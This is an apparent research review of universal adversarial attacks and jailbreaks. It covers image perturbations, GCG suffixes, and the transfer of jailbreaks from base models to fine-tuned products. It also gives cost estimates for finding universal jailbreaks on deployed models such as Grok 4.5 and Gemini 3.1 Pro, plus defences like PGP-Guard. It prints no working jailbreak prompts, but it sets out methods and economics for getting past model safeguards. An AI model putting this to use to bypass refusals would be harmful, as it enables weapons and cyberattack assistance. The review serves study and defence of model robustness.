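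Poor transfer can help an owner identify copies of an agent. *FLARE* (2023) describes searching for masks that fool the agent but not independently trained ones, and using those masks as fingerprints.

### Why one perturbation works on many images

Random noise of the same size is much less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a random perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, while a universal one fooled it on 85%. They estimated that random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to change most labels.

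By the same estimate, a perturbation made for a single image needs a norm of only about 50. Random noise must be about √d times as long to work, where d is the number of colour values in an image, here roughly 150,000. To use one perturbation on many images, an attacker therefore has to make it some 40 times as long as one fitted to a single image, though this is still only about a tenth as long as random noise that works.

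They attribute this to the boundaries between labels running in similar directions around different images. To test this, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images, which points straight at the nearest boundary. If the boundaries were unrelated, these perturbations would point evenly in all directions, but most lay close to a few directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions, again with a norm of 2,000, fooled 38% of a new set of images, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise.

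That experiment is good evidence that shared directions help. They also explain why a few hundred training images are enough, since the attacker has to learn only a small set of directions. But shared directions can't fully explain why one perturbation works on most images. If a classifier has two labels and a flat boundary between them, the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label lies along the same line for every image, yet adding v pushes images with one label across the boundary and images with the other label further from it. To fool the classifier on most images, v has to push them towards regions where it assigns a different label.

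For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which new label most images in each category received. The categories fell into separate groups, and within each group most images received the same label. The algorithm was not designed to target these dominant labels. The team hypothesized that the labels take up large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in a fixed direction often ends in one of those regions. Three years later, Chaubey and colleagues still gave the shared boundary directions as a main reason that universal perturbations exist.

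### From classifiers to vision-language models

More recent work concerns models that handle both images and text. *CLIP*, the best known of those that match pictures with captions, is also the image-reading component of many larger systems, so it is shared in much the same sense as a shared prime. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports universal perturbations against CLIP that carry over to other data, models and tasks.

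A perturbation usually succeeds less often on models other than the one it was made for. In *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), a perturbation made for the model X-VLM disrupted the matching of pictures and captions in 89% to 95% of cases on X-VLM and 23% to 63% on other models. An earlier method did almost as well on X-VLM but succeeded in only 6% to 32% of cases on the others. Transfer therefore depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation as well as on how similar the models are. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still found limited transfer in some settings, especially with small perturbations.

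Other vision-language models write text in answer to a picture and a question. An attacker can try to make a picture that acts as a universal jailbreak. This is harder than changing a label, because almost any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, but a jailbroken model has to write an answer that helps with the particular request.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such pictures on more than 40 openly available models. They optimised each picture to make harmful answers more likely across a whole set of requests. They tried it on requests outside that set and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. They called a picture universal if it led to many kinds of harmful answer, but set no minimum share of requests for which it had to work.

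The picture always worked on the model it was made for, usually after fewer than 500 optimisation steps. It had almost no effect on other models, even when they used the same image-reading component or the same language model. A picture made for eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Making it took about as many steps as making a picture for one model, but every step involves all eight models, so the attacker saves little computation by combining them.

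The attack transferred only between very similar models. The team trained several models from the same starting point and varied one detail of the training. With the picture, the attacked model's answers scored about 87.5% on the judge's scale. On versions trained with additional data, the same picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attack was also weaker on a model trained for three passes through the same data instead of one, which scored about 40% with the picture and 30% without it. A picture made for eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as one made for the target itself, except on a model whose training had an extra stage.

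The most informative result for the comparison with cryptography is that sharing an image-reading component was not enough for an attack to transfer between models, whereas a shared prime exposes every server that uses it. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised each picture against a whole model, including the connector that passes visual information to the language model, so changing any of these parts could make the attack fail. An attack computed on CLIP alone might affect more of the systems that contain CLIP, but it would not necessarily make them answer forbidden requests.

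In the team's tests, one straightforward method failed consistently across a wide range of models, all from 2024 or earlier. The team did not claim that transferable images were impossible.

### Competing explanations for the failures

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that a picture gives the attacker too much freedom. Their pictures had 786,432 colour values, each with 256 options, so the number of possible pictures has about 1.9 million digits. A well-known attack that did transfer between language models used text suffixes, and the number of possible suffixes has only about 100 digits. With so many possible pictures, the optimisation can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of a single model. This would also explain why optimising a picture against eight models took no more steps than optimising it against one.

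*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation, based on where an attack enters a model. Suppose two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently inside. Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But a change designed for one network's internal representation may do nothing when applied to the other's, because the same numbers mean something different there.

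They worked this out for a simple network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers representing the input and w is a list of weights. The second network has the same representation, rotated at random, and weights that compensate for the rotation. Adding the most damaging change to the first network's representation does an amount of harm, and adding it to the second does a fraction R of that amount. R averages zero, and its typical size is about

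√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Gupta and colleagues then tested universal perturbations on ten small image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They computed perturbations from 20 images of one category to produce a chosen wrong label. Perturbations applied to the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the team had not used to compute them. Perturbations inserted at a later layer of the network rarely worked on any other classifier. Using more classifiers to compute a perturbation made no clear difference. This was an easy test of transfer because the classifiers had the same design and training data, but the two kinds of attack still gave clearly different results.

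To apply this to vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues treated text as the model's real input and a picture as a change to its internal representation. The connector turns a picture into lists of numbers that go straight into the language model, bypassing its vocabulary. Consistent with this, they found that adversarial pictures could transfer between models that represented images in very similar ways. The argument is weaker for models that learn from text and pictures together from the start, because pictures are as much a real input to them as text.

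The more recent *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between models from a method that restricts which patterns the picture can contain and rewards answers for their meaning instead of their exact wording. It attributes earlier failures to overfitting, in which the attacker tunes the picture too closely to one model. If independent tests confirm the result, it would support the suspicion that earlier attackers had too much freedom, but it would not rule out the explanation based on internal representations, because different models may happen to represent the restricted patterns in similar ways.

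## Laboratory experiments on language models: one prompt, many requests and many models

An attacker can reuse a jailbreak by adding the same text to many requests to one model, or by sending the same text to many models. The best-known attack of this kind was supposed to allow both. In later experiments, prompts that worked at all worked fairly reliably across requests, but they transferred to other models anywhere from almost never to most of the time.

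### One prompt for many requests

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When it did, a trigger cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. In a question-answering task, another trigger made the model give the attackers' chosen answer to 72% of "why" questions.

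Longer triggers reduce accuracy more. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger reduced a small model's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger reduced it to 0.4%.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used this kind of search to overcome refusals. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix to add to a request by replacing one token of the suffix at a time. The attacker needs a copy of the model. To make the suffix reusable, the attacker searches for one that works on several requests together. The method got Vicuna, an openly available chat model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

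Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran a better test of reuse in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used GCG to compute suffixes from 25 requests, then tried them on 25 new ones and on 418 more from four other collections. They reported the share of requests each suffix worked on, without setting a minimum for calling it universal. On four models trained to refuse using example answers, the suffixes did better on the 25 new requests than on the original 25. They also worked on hate speech and other subjects absent from the original requests.

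Results were weaker on one of the four collections. This may be partly due to its questions, at least one of which, about where Dutch people live, is innocuous. Meade and colleagues also pointed out that all their requests were of similar length, and that a suffix might work less well after a long request.

These experiments allow a rough estimate of when a reusable suffix starts to save time. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours to find each suffix, while a GCG search for a single request takes about 10 minutes, according to a later study by Tan and colleagues. If both succeed equally often, the reusable suffix breaks even after 1,440/10 = 144 requests. The two teams used different models and may have used different hardware, so only the order of magnitude is informative. It lies between the break-even points for Oechslin's table, at about six passwords, and for a universal perturbation,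 at thousands of images. The difference again comes from the time a direct attack takes, which here is minutes.

The estimate assumes that the search succeeds. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's chat model, two of three suffixes failed on all 25 requests they were made for. The average success rate over the three was 4%, so the third must have worked on about 12%, or three requests. An attacker with these results runs the search three times, using P each time, and gets one suffix that rarely works.

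### One prompt for many models

Wallace and colleagues computed their triggers on one model and found that the triggers transferred to other models on every task they tried. The triggers for the sentence-pair task exploited biases in the training data. Two models that learn the same shortcut from the same data can share a weakness even if they have nothing else in common.

Zou and colleagues searched on several models at once to find suffixes that would transfer to others. They computed suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and on a related open model, Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models they could not inspect. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% of requests to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% of requests to Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

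Meade and colleagues repeated the search with three of the same combinations of models, computed three suffixes for each combination, and tested them on 13 open models. They reported the average increase in harmful answers. Suffixes from two combinations showed some transfer to MPT-7B, and suffixes from the two that used only Vicuna showed some transfer to Guanaco. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling.

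Computing suffixes on the more resistant models did not help them transfer. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, even though the two models differ mainly in size. No suffix computed on any other model transferred to either. Meade and colleagues claimed that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

### Why the results disagree

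Meade and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how developers had trained the target to refuse. Some developers use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Others add preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare answers and training favours the better ones. The Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, which had undergone preference optimisation for safety, resisted almost every suffix.

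In one experiment, a model learned to refuse harmful requests but was much easier to attack than the model it copied. Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, on answers from the chat version. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests on average, about as few as the chat version. But GCG broke it within the first few steps of the search, while the chat version was much slower and harder to break.

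Preference optimisation cannot fully explain why some models resist transferred suffixes. OpenChat resisted some of them without preference optimisation for safety, and GPT-3.5 was vulnerable despite having had it. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, a difference hidden by Zou and colleagues' combined figure of "up to 84%" for the two models. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT answers could explain why GPT-3.5 was vulnerable. Commercial models are poor evidence either way, because a company may have blocked known suffixes or added filters without saying so.

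The two teams also scored answers differently. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense could count as a success. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, and subtracted the rate of harmful answers without a suffix. The subtraction matters for weakly protected models such as Koala, which answered 32% of the requests harmfully with no attack. Llama Guard does not check whether a harmful answer helps with the request, so neither score measures how useful the answers are to an attacker.

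When Meade and colleagues went back to using the phrase list and randomly chosen requests, the transfer rates on the open models they rechecked were close to those Zou and colleagues had reported. The original measurements therefore seem sound, but the claim of universal transfer went beyond the models tested.

The average success rate over several suffix searches measures how dependable the method is, but an attacker can discard the failures and keep the best suffix. Failed searches add to the one-time work P but don't lower the success rate s, which depends only on the suffix the attacker uses.

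### From a base model to its descendants

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download. An attacker could therefore work on the public base model and use the results against products that nobody outside the company has seen. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* with eight base models. All eight were finished chat models that already refused harmful requests, although the paper calls them "pretrained".

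The team fine-tuned each base model separately on five harmless data sets, producing five descendants: two trained on general instructions, two on programming tasks and one on school mathematics. Using only the base model, they then made prompts for 100 harmful requests and sent those prompts to the descendants. Each prompt was for one request, so prompts were reused across models but not across requests. A prompt counted as a success only if another language model judged that it had worked on both the base model and the descendant.

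The team compared GCG with their own method, Probe-Guided Projection. The table gives the success rate on each base model and the average success rate over its five descendants.

| Base model | GCG, base | GCG, descendants | New method, base | New method, descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 87% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 82% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 96% | 75.8% |
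| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 92% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 100% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 99% | 85.6% |

Dividing the descendant rate by the base rate gives roughly the share of working prompts that still work after fine-tuning. This share is 36% to 56% for GCG and 67% to 89% for the new method. A descendant therefore inherits many, but not all, of its base model's weaknesses.

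These results also qualify the earlier finding about preference optimisation. All eight base models had undergone reinforcement learning, seven of them from human feedback, and the new method still usually broke them. When the team added another round of reinforcement learning from human feedback after fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on the descendants fell by only 5 to 13 percentage points. This kind of training seems to make the search harder for GCG without removing the weakness. Tan and colleagues also had an easier task than Meade and colleagues, because each of their prompts had to work for only one request.

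Inheritance did not depend much on how the team adapted the model. Success rates were similar when they trained only a small set of added weights or stored the weights at lower precision. The rates were between 52% and 64% on two 70-billion-parameter models, but the team adapted these only with the lighter kind of fine-tuning, which changes the base model least. Companies that retrain a large model more heavily might see less inheritance.

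The success rates depend on a judge model's verdicts. Two people checked a sample of 50 answers that the judge had marked successful, all from one descendant of Llama 2 7B. They found that 74% contained specific, usable content and the rest were vague or incomplete. Counting only usable answers would lower the success rate on that descendant from 69% to about 51%.

Tan and colleagues put the time per prompt at about 3 minutes, compared with 10 for GCG, but this excludes most of the preparation. The new method first needs about 400 GCG prompts to learn from, which take 67 hours to produce at 10 minutes each. It also needs several fine-tuned models related to the target. Making four of them takes about 3 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, though an attacker can often download them instead.

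For 100 requests, the total is therefore about 75 hours, however many products share the base model. Running GCG directly would take about 17 hours per product, so the preparation saves time once there are five or more products. It also lets the attacker attack products whose weights are secret, on which GCG cannot run.

### Predicting which prompts will transfer

Tan and colleagues then investigated why only some prompts still work after the model is fine-tuned. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, its internal state. The team recorded these states in the base model and trained a linear classifier on them to predict whether the prompt would also work on a descendant. They trained it with results from some descendants and tested it on one they had left out.

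For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were correct at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This held even when the descendant left out was the one trained on mathematics and the others were trained on general instructions or programming. An attacker can therefore estimate from the base model alone whether a prompt is likely to transfer.

The new method uses the linear classifier to steer its search towards prompts that should transfer. Two classifiers that were more flexible than the linear one predicted transfer slightly better, with accuracies of 80.5% and 82.7% against 77.4%. But prompts made with their guidance succeeded only 2% and 3% of the time, compared with 69% for prompts guided by the linear classifier. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has found the cause of transfer.

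The steering also accounts for only part of the success. When the team gave it a fifth of its full weight in the search, prompts still worked on 56% of requests to one descendant, and the best setting raised this to 66%. Much of the improvement over GCG must come from the method being better at breaking the base model.

Why some prompts are more reusable than others remains largely unexplained. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* suggested that the explanation might be geometric. The linear classifier fits that idea because it in effect finds a direction in the model's internal space along which prompts become more transferable. However, the classifier covers transfer between related models and does not explain why one suffix works for many requests.

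### A secret rearrangement as a defence

Tan and colleagues proposed that a company should rearrange the public base model before fine-tuning it and keep the arrangement secret. Their defence, PGP-Guard, reorders units inside the network and multiplies some weights by random factors, with matching changes elsewhere that cancel the effect. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, but its internal numbers differ.

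The defence cut the average attack success rate on descendants from 63–89% to 16–34%. None of the six existing defences tested brought it below 47%. One of them, a filter for unnatural text, had no effect because the prompts read like ordinary language. Performance on normal tasks changed little. The largest reported loss was about four percentage points, on a check of whether generated code was valid. An attacker who guessed at the arrangement ten times reached a success rate of about 30% with the best guess, and each guess took roughly 12 GPU-hours.

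It is not obvious why this works. Gupta and colleagues' argument implies that a prompt affects two networks equally if they have different internal numbers but produce the same outputs, so any protection must arise during the later fine-tuning. Changing the order of units should make no difference to fine-tuning, because ordinary training treats every unit alike. The random factors can matter because they change how strongly a training step affects different parts of the network.

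If so, the defence may work by changing how fine-tuning alters the model's behaviour, rather than by hiding a shared weakness. Another of the team's results also suggests this. Prompts often succeeded more than 60% of the time on descendants of a completely different base model, about twice the highest average rate on the rearranged models. Losing the connection to the base model cannot by itself explain such a large drop. Attacking the rearranged models directly would show whether they had become harder to break in general.

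### How far the base model resembles a shared prime

A base model resembles a shared Diffie-Hellman prime in that the attacker can do the main work before a particular product exists. The attacker must know which base model the product uses, and a company may not disclose this. But some companies advertise it, and Tan and colleagues cite research that identified the base model from a product's answers with more than 90% accuracy.

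The shared component has to include the safety training. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned several models from the raw version of Llama 2 7B, which is also the starting point for Meta's chat model, but suffixes made on those models had almost no effect on the chat model. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the descendants started from a finished chat model and inherited its way of refusing. The attacks may carry over because of a weakness in how that model learned to refuse. If so, models from companies that add their own safety training to a raw model would have less of this weakness in common.

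The work also covers less than a database of logarithms, which can be used against every key exchange under its prime. A prompt from Tan and colleagues' method works for only one request, so the attacker must make a new prompt for each request. More recently, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) aim for wider coverage in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, where they report suffixes that transfer across models made by merging several fine-tuned versions of one base model.

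The biggest difference from the cryptographic attack is that prompts made on one base model often work on products built on another, whereas stored logarithms help only with their own prime. Tan and colleagues found that success rates were usually highest when the base models matched, but in one case prompts made on Qwen worked better on a model derived from DeepSeek than on one derived from Qwen.

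The weakest source for such transfer was Llama 2 13B, whose prompts succeeded on about 37% of requests to descendants of other base models, compared with 62% on its own descendant trained on the same data. If a company moved from Llama 2 13B to an unrelated base model, the attacker would on average need about 1.7 times as many requests per success. By comparison, when a server moves to an unshared prime, the attacker must repeat the whole precomputation P.

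This depends heavily on how the attacker makes the prompts. In the same study, GCG prompts computed on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together succeeded on 40.2% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% for Llama 2 13B and 1.4% for Llama 3 8B. These results alone would suggest that switching base models gives good protection.

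## Tests of deployed models: what a universal jailbreak costs to find

Most of the laboratory experiments were on models that anyone can download. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights secret, can filter requests and answers, and can close an attacker's account. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested seven models sold this way in June and July 2026 and estimated, in dollars, the one-time work P of finding a universal jailbreak.

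### How FAR.AI searched

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques to work with any request. A variant is a fixed combination of techniques into which an attacker can insert a request. More than 100 million variants are possible, and the team tested 1,500. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together the other 500.

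The team tried these variants on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A variant counted as universal for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

Trying every variant on every request would have taken too many queries, so the team eliminated weak variants early. It tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain only if at least four worked. The remaining variants then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 54 of all 72. A variant that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first test, while one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance.

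Another language model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful information it contained. Team members also labelled 600 answers by hand. The automatic judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The team did not check whether the answers were accurate.

### What the search found

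| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every variant.

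The expert's choices made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert relied on experience of which techniques tend to work and had not adapted the variants to any particular model.

The dollar figures are averages, and multiplying them by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The Gemini average is imprecise because it is based on only 18 successes. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about $180 to $440, compared with about $46 to $74 for Grok.

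*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, overstated what $58 buys by describing an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

Filters on requests may explain part of the difference between domains. When the team sent requests with no jailbreak, Grok's service blocked more than 80% of those about biology before the model could answer, and none about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini's service blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else. Claude's blocked every request in every domain. OpenAI's service blocked few requests about chemistry or explosives, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every variant in both domains. The model's training, or filters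 on its answers, must have provided much of the protection in those two domains.

### The cost formula

An average of $58 per jailbreak can misrepresent what an attacker would pay. The attacker may need only one jailbreak, and 63 successful variants might be 63 versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable. Their formula multiplies four quantities:

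cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy

The price per attempt depends on the length of the text and the company's charges.

For the attempts per variant, the formula assumes that the attacker first tries each variant on eight requests and continues only if at least four work. Confirming that a variant is universal then takes 103 attempts in all, including those eight. This number gives an 80% chance of accepting a variant that works on 85% of requests, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works on only 75%. If a share f of variants passes the initial check, the average number of attempts per variant is

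8 + 95f

The formula for the number of variants tried divides the size of the pool by the sum of each variant's chance of passing both checks. It also discounts variants with middling success rates, so a variant that works on exactly 75% of requests counts as a little over a third of a success.

Redundancy measures how similar the successful variants are, judged by the techniques they share. For ten equally successful variants, the factor is 1 if they share none and 10 if they are all the same, because the attacker is then looking for only one idea.

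Suppose a pool holds 1,000 variants, a tenth of them pass the initial check, and the variants' chances of passing both checks add up to 20. The attacker averages 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 attempts per variant and tries 1,000/20 = 50 variants, for a total of 875 attempts. A redundancy factor of 2 doubles this to 1,750 attempts, which would cost $175 at ten cents each.

For the models it tested, FAR.AI calculated these costs:

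| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skips the initial check and makes all 103 attempts with every variant would pay about five to eleven times as much in the domains with a finite estimate. Changing the formula's other settings also changes the dollar amounts, but in the team's tests of these settings, Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

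The order of the domains is less certain because it depends on how the cost is calculated. By simple averages, cyberattacks were Grok's weakest domain, where a universal jailbreak cost $24 to find. But by the formula, they were the most expensive of the four domains with a finite estimate. This may be because many of the successful variants for cyberattacks were near-duplicates, which lower the average cost but not the cost of finding the first.

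### What the price means per request

Dividing FAR.AI's spending by the number of attempts puts a limit on the per-target work q. The initial check alone took 40,000 attempts per model, because the team tried 1,000 random variants on 40 requests each. An attempt therefore cost at most about 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini. A universal jailbreak succeeds at least 75% of the time by definition, so s is at least 0.75. The amortised cost, (P/n + q)/s, is then at most:

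| One-time cost (P) | 1 request | 10 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, simple average ($58) | $77 | $7.85 | $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5, formula for cyberattacks ($206) | $275 | $28 | $2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, simple average ($278) | $371 | $37 | $3.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, formula for cyberattacks ($581) | $775 | $78 | $7.92 |

With more requests, the cost per success falls towards 12 cents on Grok and 17 cents on Gemini, but only for requests in a domain where the jailbreak is universal.

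The break-even point also depends on c, the cost of jailbreaking the model for a single request. The team did not measure c, but it is small for some requests. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once. For those 15, asking again cost less than a dollar, so searching for a universal jailbreak would waste money.

The prices leave out most of the labour. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of researchers to build, and a way to tell which answers are useful. An hour of an expert's time could easily cost more than the $58.

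They also assume that the company lets the attacker continue. Random search took an average of at least 630 attempts for each universal jailbreak on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini, nearly all of them requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A company that monitors its users could close the account long before the search succeeds. The attacker would then have to pay for new accounts or spread the attempts over many accounts and a longer time. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak avoids both the one-time work of finding it and the risk of losing accounts during the search.

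### Why finding nothing does not prove security

When random search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI reported a minimum cost of about $14,200, based on the "rule of three" from statistics. If more than about three in 1,000 possible variants were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would have contained at least one of them more than 95% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, the true share is below three in 1,000, and an attacker would have to try more than 330 variants on average to find one.

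This guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it does not rule out hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks in the same pool. Three in 1,000 of 100 million combinations is 300,000. The minimum also applies only to the average attacker. If the share were three in 1,000, one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 variants, about a tenth of the average number needed.

The minimum also does not help rank the safest models, because it is $14,200 for every model and domain where random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The price per attempt presumably differs between companies, but the minimum does not reflect this.

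The automatic judge may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third of the successes that people had labelled. At that rate, a variant that always worked would score only 67% and fall short of the threshold. The miss rate cannot have been that high for every variant, because the judge passed ten of the expert's variants in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. For Claude and GPT models the miss rate is unknown, because the 200 answers from those models that people checked included no successes.

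The greatest limitation of FAR.AI's tests is that they excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly changes the input in response to the target's answers. The team used only variants fixed in advance, because running adaptive attacks on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledged that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, the ones that withstood the fixed variants. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

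Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* gives some idea of how much adaptation matters, although it measured success rates, not what it takes to find a universal jailbreak. It compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. With multiple turns, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, but it fell on three Amazon models. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

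### Reuse across domains and companies

Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain. Many of those the expert found worked in three or more, so an attacker with varied aims could spread P over more requests.

FAR.AI's counts also show that jailbreaks can be reused on models from different companies. Of the same 500 expert variants, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 variants, or half of those universal on Gemini, were also universal on Grok, though not necessarily in the same domain. An attacker could make this list once and would then only need to try it on each new model.

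The overlap does not necessarily mean that Grok and Gemini share a weakness. So many variants worked on each model that about 178 would be universal on both even if the successes were unrelated. The team did find that some techniques raised success rates on both models and in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. None of the 500 variants was universal on Claude or GPT models, so a list that contains universal jailbreaks for two companies' models may contain none for a third's.

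A newer model from the same company is not always safer. Among the expert's variants, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as Grok 4.3, and random search found more in total for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's $58 price for a universal jailbreak may no longer describe SpaceXAI's current models. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reported in August that Claude Fable 5 had entered the security company's index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's order. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, put Grok 4.7 High in third place. F5 uses a different measure, so its ranking does not give a new price.

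### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute stated that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. To meet the Institute's threshold, an attack must work reliably across a range of malicious requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI did not test the accuracy of answers.

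The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took an expert 10 minutes, and jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The comparison covers only two unnamed models, so the increase may partly reflect a difference between companies.

The 40-fold increase reflects both stronger safeguards and the lack of a ready-made attack. In the 10-minute case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so someone else had done most of the one-time work. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

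The Institute credited the progress partly to additional safeguards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. Anthropic put the classifiers through thousands of hours of red-teaming and, according to Timm and colleagues, deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described a more efficient version in 2026. Timm and colleagues thought the strongest safeguards in their own tests came from more than a year of such work on several layers of defence.

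Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's team, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team took five hours to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards against other harmful content. He also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models.

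In 2026 the Institute still found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

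A few months later, FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.5 using its fixed variants. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime and the Institute's experts could tailor an attack to this model.

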